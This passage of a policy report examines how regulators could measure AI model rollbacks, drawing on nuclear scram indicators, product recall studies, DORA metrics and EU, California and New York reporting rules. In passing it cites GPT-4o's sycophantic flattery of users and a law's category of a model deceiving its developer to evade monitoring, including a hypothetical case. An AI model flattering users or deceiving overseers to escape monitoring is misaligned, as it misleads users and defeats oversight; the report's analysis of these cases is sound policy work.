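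The NRC discussed the proposal at a public meeting on April 23 and acknowledged receiving it, according to Benney (2026) in *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bi-Monthly Public Meeting*. NEI had written the proposal for a comprehensive review of all the indicators, but the NRC had since narrowed that plan and would consider them case by case.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Manual scrams and reversals are both protective acts that also reveal a fault. The scrams at Salem stopped the reactor and eventually led investigators to a broken safety system, much as the rollback of GPT-4o removed a sycophantic update and exposed a gap in OpenAI's testing. Counting either one gives a regulator useful information, but it also gives the people responsible a reason to delay acting.

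But a reactor operator gains less by waiting than an AI developer does. Suppose an operator thinks the plant has a 30% chance of recovering without a scram. If it doesn't recover, the automatic system will probably shut it down, and the count will go up anyway. Waiting therefore avoids only 0.3 scrams on average. AI models have no comparable automatic shutdown, so a developer that leaves a defective model in service usually avoids a reversal unless a scandal or a government forces one. If counting discourages manual scrams even slightly, it could discourage reversals considerably more.

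AI developers also have few rules like those that guide reactor operators. Operators are trained and licensed, and they have written procedures for alarms and emergencies. An operator who follows the procedure can defend a scram whatever it does to the plant's figures, and an inspector can check later whether the procedure called for one. Most of the twelve AI companies in the review of safety policies described earlier scored very poorly on quantitative thresholds, so an outsider often can't tell when a developer should have acted.

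After a scram, the plant's owner loses electricity sales until the reactor restarts, but the control room operator is not normally responsible for revenue, and the NRC expects managers to shield plant staff from financial pressure. At an AI company, the executives who decide on a reversal are usually responsible for revenue too, so they would have strong reasons to hesitate even if nobody counted reversals. Counting them would mainly affect close decisions, which a small extra disincentive could change.

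The NRC can also check its figures against an independent record. Plants submit their indicator data voluntarily, but federal rules separately require them to report scrams, and the staff used those reports to identify the 13 that the replacement would have missed. A regulator trying to repeat this exercise for AI would have no complete list of reversals to test a definition against.

Finally, scrams are common enough to study. US reactors had 92 in 2000, a little under one per reactor. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% fall in the rate of such events, an analyst would need about 350 events before the change and an equally long period after it. At that year's rate, US reactors would take nearly four years to produce 350 scrams, or nearly eight years to produce 350 manual ones if half were manual. Ten AI developers with two reversals a year each would take more than 17 years to produce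 350 reversals.

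## Studies of what makes firms recall sooner or later

The NRC's pilot did not settle whether counting a protective act makes people slower to take it. Research on product recalls comes closer to an answer. Companies start most recalls themselves, and each recall costs money and reveals a problem to customers and investors. If expense and bad publicity delay corrective action in any industry, the delay should appear in recall records.

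### When a penalty changes the decision

A firm that knows of a defect will reverse the release if leaving it in place would probably cost more:

q × L > C + P

L is the firm's loss if outsiders discover the defect while the product is still in use, and q is the chance that they do. C is the cost of reversing. P is any penalty for reversing, such as a fine, a damaged reputation or a worse figure in a regulator's published table. If the regulator also punishes firms for hiding a known defect, a concealment penalty K adds to the loss, and the left side becomes q × (L + K).

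Suppose, with invented figures, that L is $10 million, q is 40% and C is $3 million.

| Penalties | Expected cost of leaving the defect | Cost of reversing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 × 10 = $4 million | $3 million | Reverse |
| $2 million for reversing | $4 million | 3 + 2 = $5 million | Leave in place |
| $2 million for reversing, $5 million for concealment | 0.4 × (10 + 5) = $6 million | $5 million | Reverse |

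The concealment penalty, K, has to be larger than the penalty for reversing, P, because the firm pays K only if someone finds out. To cancel P, K must equal P / q, which is $5 million here. If only the firm's own engineers are likely to notice the defect and q is 10%, K must be $20 million. That only restores the original incentive, and at 10% the firm would still not have reversed, because waiting had an expected cost of $1 million and reversing cost $3 million. For the firm to reverse despite the $2 million penalty, K would have to be more than $40 million.

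### Rewarding firms that report themselves

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) studies the same problem for people and firms that can report their own harmful acts. Someone who reports is certain to pay a sanction r. Someone who stays silent pays a larger sanction s, but only if the authority investigates and finds out, which happens with probability q. A party that cares only about expected cost reports when r is no more than q × s. In the example, r and q × s are equal, since 40% of $5 million is $2 million.

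The best scheme in their model sets the sanction for reporting, r, equal to the expected sanction for not reporting, q × s. Everyone who commits the harmful act then reports it, which saves the authority the cost of investigating them. The act is no more attractive than before, because the expected sanction is the same either way. For AI, this means that penalizing a developer for reversing a release need not be a mistake. The penalty also falls on having released a defective model, so it gives developers a reason to test more carefully, but it does harm when defects are easy to conceal.

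Kaplow and Shavell think offenders often have too little reason to report themselves, because in practice the discount for doing so is often modest even when those who stay silent have a good chance of escaping punishment. They also argue that the discount should depend on how much the authority already knows. If the fine for a silent offender who is caught is $20 million and the chance of discovery is 10%, a firm that reports itself should pay no more than $2 million. If the chance is 90%, it can pay up to $18 million. By that logic, a developer that reverses a release before anyone has complained deserves much gentler treatment than Google did when it paused Gemini's images of people after a public outcry.

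Two features of the model fit reversals badly. In the model, a party that reports bears only the sanction, whereas a developer that reverses a release also bears C. If C is high enough, the developer won't reverse the release even if it would face no penalty for doing so. The model also assumes that people know what they have done, though Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge that a firm may not realise, for example, that a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. A heavy penalty for hiding known defects could encourage a developer to monitor less so that it finds fewer.

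Kaplow and Shavell's model understates the case for leniency. The main benefit of self-reporting in the model is cheaper enforcement, and only a footnote mentions that early reports can also limit the harm, as with a toxic spill. With a defective AI model, stopping the harm is the main reason to want a quick reversal.

### An experiment with device managers

The decision rule assumes that managers weigh costs. In *The decision to recall*, Ball, Shah and Donohue (2018) studied how managers actually decide. They interviewed regulators and people in the medical device industry to find factors that might influence a recall, then ran an experiment with 167 managers at a large device company. Managers were less likely to recall a device if a physician could spot the defect before using it, and more likely if they understood the defect's root cause. The researchers repeated the experiment with 614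 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

A second study, with another 372 people from the same site, looked at the reasons for these decisions. When physicians could detect the defect, participants' judgments of the harm to patients helped explain their reluctance to recall, as did their judgments of the recall's cost, to a lesser extent. Understanding the root cause affected decisions by changing how expensive participants thought the recall would be. HealthExec notes that finding the cause can make a recall cheaper, presumably because the company can then recall only the affected units.

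Because the researchers controlled the scenarios, the results are good evidence that perceived cost affects the decision. A public count that made recalls seem more costly would probably make some managers less willing to order one. But harm influenced the managers more than cost did, which suggests that a small penalty would seldom stop them from ordering a recall for a defect they considered dangerous. The experiment did not vary a regulatory penalty, so it can't show how large the effect would be. The managers also had no bonus or career at stake, which may have made it easier to put patients first.

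The finding about root causes probably applies less to AI. OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o before publishing what it called an early assessment of the cause. It could do so because the developer of a hosted model can move every user to an older version, whatever went wrong with the new one. By contrast, a device maker that doesn't know the cause may not know which devices to recall.

The finding about detection is more relevant because a developer may tolerate a fault if it expects users to notice wrong answers and ignore them. That is a reasonable expectation when errors are obvious, but it is dangerous with flattery because people are least likely to notice flattery when it influences them.

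### Waiting for a competitor to go first

*Hiding in the Herd* (Mukherjee, Ball and colleagues, 2022) analysed 3,117 US car recalls over 48 years and found that 73% came in clusters. A typical cluster began after 16 days without a recall, lasted 34 days and included 7.6 recalls after the first.

Some bunching would happen by chance, since the sample averages one recall every 5.6 days. The team therefore used a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another. The fall in share value after the first recall in a cluster was up to 67% larger than after the later ones. The advantage of recalling later shrank as time passed after the first recall, and the first firm's fall was larger if it followed a long period without recalls.

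This gives car makers a clear motive to wait for someone else to recall first, and it suggests, but doesn't prove, that they do. Several makers may buy the same faulty part and discover the problem within weeks of each other. Astvansh, Ball and Josefy (2022), in *The Recall Decision Exposed*, classified 47% of car recalls as involving a supplier. One company's recall may also prompt others to check their own cars, which would be a good effect of publicity.

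To tell whether a company delayed a recall or had only just discovered the defect, researchers need to know when it first learned of the defect. Kaitlin Wowak, who co-wrote the clustering study, says in a Mendoza School of Business release that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, does not require companies to report that date. She thinks requiring it would discourage companies from hiding their recalls among those of other companies. The Kelley School of Business adds that the date should be public and searchable.

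Car makers have to describe the main events that led to a recall, but the date they became aware of the problem has to be picked out of the text. Astvansh, Ball and Josefy had research assistants search 82,785 files for this date for 2,120 recalls between 2009 and 2018. The average time from awareness to recall ranged from 124 days at Jaguar to 733 days at Suzuki. At General Motors, individual recalls took from 5 to 2,581 days.

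The companies supply these dates and have a reason to choose late ones. The researchers checked the dates against owners' complaints to NHTSA and found an earlier matching complaint for only 21 recalls. That is somewhat reassuring, but complaints to the regulator can't show when a company's own engineers first saw a fault.

Recalls took longer on average when they covered more vehicles. High costs may have made the companies hesitate, or large problems may have taken longer to investigate. The delay may also have made the recall larger, because the factory kept producing defective cars in the meantime. Exposure to a defective AI model also grows for as long as the model stays in use.

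### Recalls that the government starts

If cost delays voluntary action, regulators should start the recalls that companies least want to make. Rupp and Taylor (2002), in *Who Initiates Recalls and Who Cares?*, tested this on recalls by the six largest car makers from 1980 to 1998. The government tended to start recalls that were larger, addressed less hazardous defects, or involved older models or financially weak companies. Manufacturers were more likely to start inexpensive recalls.

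Most of this fits the decision rule. Cheap recalls have a low C, and hazardous defects have a high L because injured drivers sue. The effect of financial weakness fits Kaplow and Shavell's assumption that a sanction cannot exceed what the offender owns. A company close to bankruptcy has less to lose from a future lawsuit, but it must pay for a recall now.

In a supplementary analysis by Rupp and Taylor, however, larger recalls were significantly more likely to be initiated by the government at Ford, Chrysler and Toyota, but not at General Motors, Honda or Nissan.

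More recent data show the same overall pattern. NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) separates recalls that the agency influenced from those it did not.

| Vehicle recalls, 2005–2025 | Recalls | Vehicles | Average vehicles per recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not influenced by NHTSA | 13,024 | 331 million | 25,400 |
| Influenced by NHTSA | 1,944 | 216 million | 110,900 |

Recalls that NHTSA influenced were, on average, more than four times as large as those it did not. This may be because car makers resist large recalls, or because an agency with limited staff focuses on the defects that affect the most people. The share of vehicle recalls that NHTSA influenced fell from 28% in 2005 to 2% in 2022, then rose to 11% in 2025. Changes this large could reflect the agency's priorities as much as the companies' willingness to act.

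Astvansh, Ball and Josefy found that companies took longer to issue recalls that NHTSA influenced, and they suspect that the agency steps in after a company has delayed. The worst outcome of a penalty would be that it leads a company to hide a defect successfully. Neither data set can test for this, because both contain only defects that led to a recall.

### Executives with more to lose

A more direct way to study visible costs is to compare executives who bear different portions of them. Mukherjee, Ball and two other researchers examined 2,144 medical device recalls at 50 public companies from 2002 to 2015. According to the University of Illinois, a 2% increase in the percentage of shares that the chief executive owned was associated with a 26-day delay in starting a recall.

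Executives who own more shares lose more when a recall lowers the share price, so this is some of the best evidence that visible costs delay recalls. But companies did not assign shares at random, and chief executives with large holdings may, for example, run younger companies or have more power to overrule their safety staff.

The same study found that waiting another three weeks nearly doubled the average stock market penalty. The effect was concentrated in recalls for severe defects and was not significant for minor ones. Investors seem to impose their own penalty for concealment, yet executives still delay, perhaps because they don't know about the penalty or hope the defect will never come out. The most alarming defects may also take longest to investigate, in which case the delay itself may cost less than it appears to.

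Carrier Management (2022) reports a study by Ball and Alex Mills of 584 voluntary recalls at 125 consumer product companies from 1992 to 2016. Companies issued recalls at a 77% higher rate in roughly the first three years of a chief executive's tenure than later. Ball links the pattern to chief executives' wish to avoid blame. A new leader can attribute a defect to the previous one, which lowers P in the decision rule. The pattern could also arise because new leaders tend to review a company's problems and boards sometimes replace the old leader over failing products.

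The stock market penalty for a recall may vary. In a study of car recalls last revised in 1988, Bromiley and Marcus found that shareholders lost money largely in 1977–78, when enforcement was vigorous, and at Chrysler, which was vulnerable at the time. A more detailed breakdown showed no systematic losses. They doubted that the market alone could deter companies from dubious behaviour.

*The Liability of Good Reputation*, which covers car recalls from 1975 to 1999, supports the idea that a good reputation can hurt a firm when its product has a defect, because customers expected better. A public count of reversals could therefore harm the most trusted AI developers more than less trusted ones.

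### When publicity speeds recalls up

*The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls* (Astvansh, Wang and Shi, 2022) argues that news about product safety encourages voluntary recalls, and that negative coverage strengthens the effect because managers fear for the company's reputation. In the decision rule, news about a defect raises q and L, which gives the firm more reason to recall. News about the recall itself raises P, which gives the firm less reason to recall, so a regulator that publishes only reversals raises P without raising q or L.

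Costly recalls may also improve later products. Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert, in *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, studied 27 car makers from 1995 to 2011 and found that larger recalls led to fewer injuries and recalls afterwards, partly because cars became more reliable. Some of that improvement could be a return to normal after an unusually bad year. But if the effect is real, a penalty that delays some recalls could prevent others by making companies more careful.

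Researchers still know little about how these effects balance. In a review of recall research, Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) describe voluntary recalls as managers disclosing bad news about their own company, and write that several causes of recalls have been studied too little.

### Why the evidence transfers poorly to hosted models

Car recalls are slow even after the company decides on them. NHTSA reports that about a fifth of vehicle recalls from 2021 to 2025 had no final remedy within two months, and that the average completion rate for 2024 recalls was 73%. OpenAI had no parts to make or owners to find, and it moved ChatGPT's users back to an earlier GPT-4o in about 24 hours. A delay of 26 days at a device company is therefore weak evidence of how long an AI developer would hesitate.

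Cheap rollbacks don't remove the effect of a penalty, however. A penalty P changes the firm's decision on any defect whose expected cost to it lies between the recall cost, C, and C + P. If C is $3 million and P is $2 million, that range is $3 million to $5 million. If restoring an old model costs only $200,000, the range is $0.2 million to $2.2 million. The developer will now fix defects that would cost it more than $2.2 million, despite the penalty, but it will leave in place defects within the range that it would have fixed without the penalty. Some of those may cost the developer little only because the people they harm are unlikely to complain.

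Besides the technical work, C includes the effects of a rollback on customers and users. A rollback can break customers' products or take away a version that users like, and these effects vary widely between models.

Cars that receive software remotely are the closest physical comparison to AI models. Bloomberg Law's *Over-the-Air Recalls Carry Legal Risks for Auto Manufacturers* explains that owners do not have to do anything and may learn of a recall only after the repair is complete. Manufacturers have to judge whether each update legally counts as a recall, much as AI developers can decide whether to announce a fix. According to NHTSA, remote updates provided all or part of the remedy for 4.4 million vehicles recalled in 2025, about 15% of that year's total.

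Researchers could use these cars to test how much C matters by comparing how long the same manufacturer takes to decide on remote and physical recalls. If cost causes delay, the manufacturer should decide on remote recalls sooner after learning of the defect. The comparison would have to allow for software faults being easier to diagnose. It would also need new data, because the chronologies that Astvansh, Ball and Josefy collected end in 2018 and NHTSA's figures on remote updates begin in 2021.

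An experiment could test P more directly. Researchers could give managers at software companies the same description of a defective model and tell a random half of them that a regulator publishes each company's reversals. If 60% of the managers who weren't told this would reverse the release, the experiment would need about 770 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 50% among those who were. That is more than four times as many managers as Ball, Shah and Donohue recruited. Researchers could also tell a third group that the regulator penalises concealment as well, to test whether the penalty restores managers' willingness to reverse the release.

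## How a reversal indicator could be defined and reported

A regulator that worries about deterring reversals can publish how long known defects stay in service instead of the number of reversals. A count of reversals gives developers a reason to wait because it rises when they act on a defect, whereas the time in service rises when they fail to act. Existing laws supply only a small part of the data needed for either figure.

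### What developers already have to report

The European Union, California and New York have rules on reporting serious AI incidents, but none of those rules makes a voluntary rollback reportable in itself.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Must a developer report a rollback as such? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A serious incident, defined by the harm it does | Without undue delay | No |
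| EU Code of Practice | A serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | No, but an incident report must list corrective actions |
| California's SB 53 | Any of four "critical safety incidents" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | The same four | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No |

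The AI Act's reporting duty applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. An incident is serious if, for example, it leads to a death, a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Developers can follow the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Zhang and colleagues note that the Code allows two days to report an incident that disrupts critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists what a report must contain, including a timeline, the harm, the corrective actions and a root-cause analysis. The developer then sends updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

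EU officials would therefore learn a great deal about a rollback that followed a serious incident, but might not hear about one that came early enough to prevent harm. The reporting duty also depends on the developer connecting the harm to its model. OpenAI was not looking for signs of psychological distress in April 2025, so it might not have known it had anything to report.

*Article 93* also lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission's AI Office can first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2, 2026 as the start of enforcement, including model recalls. Binding commitments would give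 regulators a formal record of what a developer had promised to fix, which they would otherwise have to piece together from blog posts.

California's law has been in force since January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without authorisation, and this results in death or injury;
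- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm (the law reserves the term for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident);
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

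Gemini's pictures, GPT-4o's flattery, Grok's antisemitic posts and the bypass of Fable 5 do not clearly fit any of the four kinds. Only the fourth can apply without harm, and it could cover a model that the public never used. If GPT-6.1 Astra had deceived OpenAI to escape monitoring, OpenAI might have had to report the deception even though it cancelled the launch.

New York's governor signed the state's final version in March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. It uses the same four definitions but starts the reporting period differently. California allows 15 days from the discovery of an incident. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours run from when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one has. That wording would also suit a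 measure of time to reversal, because a developer could not delay the start by postponing its formal conclusion.

California and New York both exempt individual incident reports from public-records requests. Each state will publish annual summaries of anonymised, combined data, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Outsiders will not be able to calculate anything about a particular developer from the summaries.

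The laws help more with the denominator, the number of releases. Developers must publish a transparency report, including the release date, when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. These reports could supply a public list of releases, which no regulator had before. But large developers decide for themselves how much modification is substantial and explain their approach in their safety frameworks. System prompt edits, which led to two of Grok's failures, may never qualify.

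### What incident databases and release notes leave out

Public databases such as the AI Incident Database rely heavily on press reports, so they mainly record failures that somebody outside the company noticed. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines an incident more broadly, as an event that harmed people, property or the environment or could have done so. A defect that a developer fixes before it hurts anyone meets that definition, but journalists will rarely hear of it.

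Databases also count incidents, not releases. The sexualised images that Grok made in January 2026 could be counted as one incident or as one for each person pictured. Either way, the entry won't show how many other releases xAI made that year without trouble, and it may not record what the company did afterwards.

Release notes list many changes that no newspaper would cover, but developers write them for customers and rarely mention when staff first noticed a fault. Developers can also leave out a change, as OpenAI did at first with its accidental change to GPT-5.2 Thinking.

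One remedy is to require developers to report evidence against a model's safety as well as harm. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers write a "national security case" before each public release of a frontier system. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system doesn't pose an unacceptable threat. A developer might claim, for example, that the model cannot help a technically skilled person without cybersecurity expertise find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The developer would then have 24 hours to report any event that weakened a claim. Ortega models this on rules in nuclear power, aviation and the life sciences, some of which cover near misses.

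Amazon's report on Fable 5 would probably have counted as an incident under this scheme, though nobody is known to have suffered harm. GPT-4o's flattery would not have counted, because it has little to do with national security, but a regulator could ask for similar claims about how a model behaves toward its users. Letting developers write the claims weakens the scheme, because a developer that promised only to make "reasonable efforts" would seldom have anything to report. The regulator would therefore need to set a minimum list of claims and say how specific they must be.

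### What DORA's measures offer

Software teams have measured failed releases for more than a decade. DORA's change fail rate, the share of deployments that need immediate intervention, is one of five measures that Harvey recommends using together. Another is failed deployment recovery time, or how long a team takes to recover from such a failure.

Change fail rate and recovery time belong together. For example, two teams might each make 100 deployments. The first has ten failures and recovers from each in 20 minutes, while the second has five and takes two days each time. The second team has half the change fail rate, but its users get 240 hours of faulty service, compared with just over three for the first team's users.

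A third measure, the deployment rework rate, is the share of deployments that are unplanned and result from an incident. It would cover repairs that are not rollbacks, such as OpenAI's first edit to GPT-4o's system prompt.

Harvey's *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (2026) describes several changes to the definitions. In the first study, in 2014, the change fail rate didn't correlate significantly with the other measures, so the researchers left it out of their combined measure of performance. The next year, they added it alongside recovery time as a measure of stability. In 2023, DORA restricted recovery time to failures caused by a software change, because the old definition also included outside events such as a power cut at a data centre. Regulators would need a similar distinction for AI to avoid treating Fable 5's 19 days offline as the time Anthropic took to repair a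 fault.

Even the current definition is not quite settled. In his guide to the measures, Harvey counts deployments that "require immediate intervention", while in his history he counts those that cause failures in production. The two counts are nearly the same for a software team, which has every reason to fix a broken website, but they could differ greatly for an AI developer. A company that decides a fault needs no intervention lowers its rate under the first definition but not under the second. If a regulator adopted the first definition, a developer that left every defect in place would have a change fail rate of zero and no recovery times to report.

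Harvey warns against using the measures to compete with other teams. Finster (2022), in *How to Misuse & Abuse DORA Metrics*, also describes unintended consequences and recommends balancing the measures with others, such as effectiveness. A regulator that ranked companies would be doing much of what these practitioners advise against. DORA found that teams that release quickly also tend to have fewer failures, so a regulator shouldn't assume that a developer with many releases is careless.

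### Seven possible measures

The two DORA metrics cover how often failures occur and how quickly developers recover from them. Other measures could show who noticed a defect, whether anyone had warned of it, and whether the repair lasted.

| Measure | What it captures | Easiest way to game it | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count of reversals | Testing, detection and willingness to act, mixed together | Leave defects in place or repair them quietly | Public announcements |
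| Time to reversal | Speed of response | Choose a late starting date | Dated complaints, internal alerts and decisions |
| Exposure | How far a defect spread | Call the defect minor | Number of users on each version over time |
| Share of reversals preceded by an internal warning | Whether managers override their own staff | Discourage staff from writing warnings down | Approval records for every release |
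| Share of defects first detected by outsiders | Gaps in the developer's monitoring | Claim that staff had already noticed | Time-stamped reports from staff and outsiders |
| Recurrence after a promised fix | Whether repairs address the cause | Promise very little, or describe the next failure as a new one | A list of promises and the causes of later failures |
| Serious defects found by audit but never corrected | Defects that the developer missed or tolerated | Influence which releases the auditors examine | Access to models, logs and withdrawn versions |

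Average time to reversal can make a developer look faster if it never reverses some defective releases, because the average leaves those releases out. Suppose a developer finds serious defects in ten releases and reverses eight after two days each and the other two after 60 days. Its average is 13.6 days, but it would be two days if the developer had never reversed the last two. The regulator can prevent this by including defective releases that are still in service and counting the days so far.

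Exposure is harder to game in a harmful way, because the most obvious ways to reduce it are to release to fewer people first and to reverse sooner. If a product has 100 million daily users and the developer catches a fault after two days in a staged rollout to 1% of them, the exposure is two million user-days. If the developer releases the same fault to everyone and takes four days to reverse it, the exposure is 400 million user-days. Exposure does not measure severity, though, and a defect that gives a handful of people instructions for a weapon matters more than one that irritates millions.

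The measure of internal warnings needs records for every release, including those that went well. It also creates the worst incentive of the seven measures, because a company that never writes down its testers' doubts would have a perfect record. That company would lose information that might have stopped a bad release. A regulator could reduce this danger by requiring testers to record a verdict on every release before launch, even if they have no concerns.

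Counting defects that outsiders detect first could discourage developers from asking for outside help. A company that pays independent researchers to attack its model will hear about more defects from outsiders than one that turns researchers away. Defects found by invited testers should therefore count as the developer's own discoveries. The state reporting systems could help settle disputes over who detected a defect first, because members of the public can use them to report critical safety incidents, and the developer would not choose the dates of those reports.

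Audits are the only measure in the table that can reveal defects nobody has acted on, but they are expensive. Their results also depend on how hard the auditors look, so each developer would need auditors with similar skills and time. Even if auditors examined 30 randomly chosen releases and found no uncorrected serious defect, as many as 10% of all releases could still have one. Developers would also have to keep withdrawn versions, such as the rejected GPT-4o update, for the auditors to test.

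Some of the necessary institutions are starting to appear. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes a new centre at Binghamton University that will independently evaluate advanced AI systems, and an Illinois law that will require independent safety compliance audits from the start of 2027. The auditors will check whether developers followed the rules rather than look for defects in their models, but they will at least have a reason to ask for internal records.

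### Scoring four reversals

The following table applies the seven measures to Gemini's image generator, GPT-4o, Grok in July 2025 and Claude Fable 5. It lists the length of exposure and the number of people exposed separately because the number of people is missing in every case.

| Measure | Gemini | GPT-4o | Grok | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversals | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, largely forced |
| Time to reversal | About 1 day from the public complaints | About 4 days from the public complaints | 3 to 16 hours | At most 3 days |
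| Exposure: time in service | About 3 weeks | About 5 days | About 16 hours | About 3 days |
| Exposure: people affected | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Internal warning before release | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| First detected by | Outsiders, as far as is known | OpenAI's testers, though vaguely | Unclear; xAI credited both staff and users | Outsiders |
| Recurrence after a promised fix | None known | None known | Yes, after the promises of May 2025 | None known |
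| Defects found by audit but never corrected | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The four are tied on the raw count. Grok ranks first on time to reversal and GPT-4o last, with Gemini and Fable 5 in between, although Fable 5 could be anywhere in the top three because the date of Amazon's report is unknown. Gemini drops to last on time in service, and Grok drops from first to last on recurrence. Each measure is defensible, so the choice of weights would largely determine which ranks first in a combined score.

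The starting date matters as much as the choice of measure. GPT-4o's four days become at least four weeks when counted from the emails of March 2025. Grok's time rises from hours to as much as four days, about the same as GPT-4o's shorter figure, when counted from the antisemitic remarks that users noticed soon after Musk's announcement on July 4.

GPT-4o also shows that two of the measures can conflict. Some of OpenAI's testers sensed a problem before launch, which gives OpenAI the best result of the four on detection and the worst on internal warnings. The simplest solution is to apply the detection measure only to what happens after release. GPT-4o's entry would then be unclear, because users were complaining and OpenAI's staff were reviewing early feedback over the same weekend.

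If a regulator treated "unknown" as "no", it would reward the companies that disclosed least. It should instead ask the other three companies whether their staff had raised doubts before release.

### Counting corrections instead of reversals

A better headline figure might be the share of known serious defects that a developer corrected within a set time, such as 14 days. Reversing a release would then improve the developer's record. Any repair that worked would count, so the developer would have no reason to prefer a quiet prompt edit to a rollback, or the other way round.

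This figure would tell apart the earlier example's developers A and B, who had the same number of reversals. If both act within 14 days and make no other repairs, A scores 90% and B scores 45%.

A developer could improve its score by recording fewer defects, so the regulator would also have to publish the share of defects found by auditors that the developer had already logged. With only about two defects a year, one slow correction could halve a developer's score, so it would be fairer to combine several years of data and publish a short account of each case.

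The developer would need to file the same information about every serious defect, whether or not it reversed the release:

- the exact configuration at fault, including the system prompt and surrounding code, and the tests it ran on that configuration;
- the dates of the release, the first credible sign of the defect and the completed correction;
- how many people the defect reached;
- any warning before release, and who decided to go ahead;
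- who noticed the defect first after release;
- whether it resembles a defect that the developer had already promised to fix;
- whether the developer chose to make the correction or a government required it.

New York's "reasonable belief" test could define the first credible sign. "Serious" is harder to define, and a developer will be tempted to read it narrowly. A regulator could start from Ortega's approach and count a defect as serious whenever it contradicts a claim the developer made before release. It would also have to list the harms it cares about most, or a developer could avoid reporting them by making no claims.

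### Protecting developers that reverse quickly

Even a well-chosen figure could deter reversals if companies expected to suffer for reporting them. The first safeguard is a rule that a prompt reversal does not by itself bring a fine or count as proof of a violation. EU officials have taken a step toward such a rule. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says that the Commission does not treat a serious incident report as an admission of wrongdoing, much as EU law does not automatically punish a company for reporting a data breach. The law firm adds that it is not yet clear whether this principle will hold in practice. The principle also wouldn't bind courts outside the EU, where plaintiffs might use the report as evidence.

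The second safeguard is a penalty for hiding a known defect. New York has a limited version. The New York State Senate text allows fines of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation, including a failure to report an incident, and up to $3 million for each later one. If a developer thinks there is a 40% chance of being found out, the expected fine for a first violation is at most $400,000. The law defines large developers as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum first fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any of them. The penalty for not reporting also covers only the four kinds of critical safety incident, which leaves out nearly every reversal of the past three years.

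The effect of even these fines will depend on enforcement. New York's registration portal opened on November 10, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit a week later.

The third safeguard is to record faults caught in a staged rollout separately. Staged rollouts are meant to find faults, and a regulator that counted these like other faults would encourage developers to release to everyone at once. But a staged rollout should be defined by a maximum number of people as well as a percentage, because a test on 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025 would have reached five million people. The separate category could cover faults that reached no more than, say, 100,000 people for a week and did no serious harm.

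Finally, when a developer crosses a threshold, the regulator should only ask questions. A low threshold helps spot poor performers but produces many false alarms. If the regulator wrote to every developer with two or more reversals in a year, it would reach 91% of those that average four a year and 59% of those that average two. That would be unacceptable if the regulator were imposing fines, but it does little harm if the regulator only asks what happened.

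The regulator may not need a threshold for the number of reversals. If ten developers each had two reversals a year, there would be 20 cases, few enough for the regulator to ask about every one. Thresholds would be more useful for deciding which cases to inspect, such as those in which a defect reached more than a million people or stayed in service for more than two weeks after the first credible sign of it.

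### Whether leniency would excuse careless launches

Treating reversals leniently could encourage careless launches. If a developer can always reverse a bad release without penalty, it has less reason to look for faults beforehand, and its users become unpaid testers. The worry is reasonable because the developer doesn't bear most of the harm that a defect does to its users.

In a hypothetical case, an extra month of testing costs a developer $1 million and cuts the chance of a serious defect from 30% to 10%. If a release has a serious defect, the developer always finds it and reverses the release, which costs $3 million.

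| | Expected cost without the extra testing | Expected cost with it | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalties | 0.3 × 3 = $0.9 million | 1 + 0.1 × 3 = $1.3 million | Skip the testing |
| $2 million penalty if a defect follows skipped testing | 0.3 × (3 + 2) = $1.5 million | $1.3 million | Do the testing |

The penalty in the second row is for the careless launch, so in principle it applies whether or not the developer reverses the release. A regulator can therefore be lenient about reversals and strict about testing. New York's law already allows this kind of penalty, since the state can fine large developers that fail to follow their own safety frameworks. However, developers write these frameworks themselves, and the frameworks cover only catastrophic risks.

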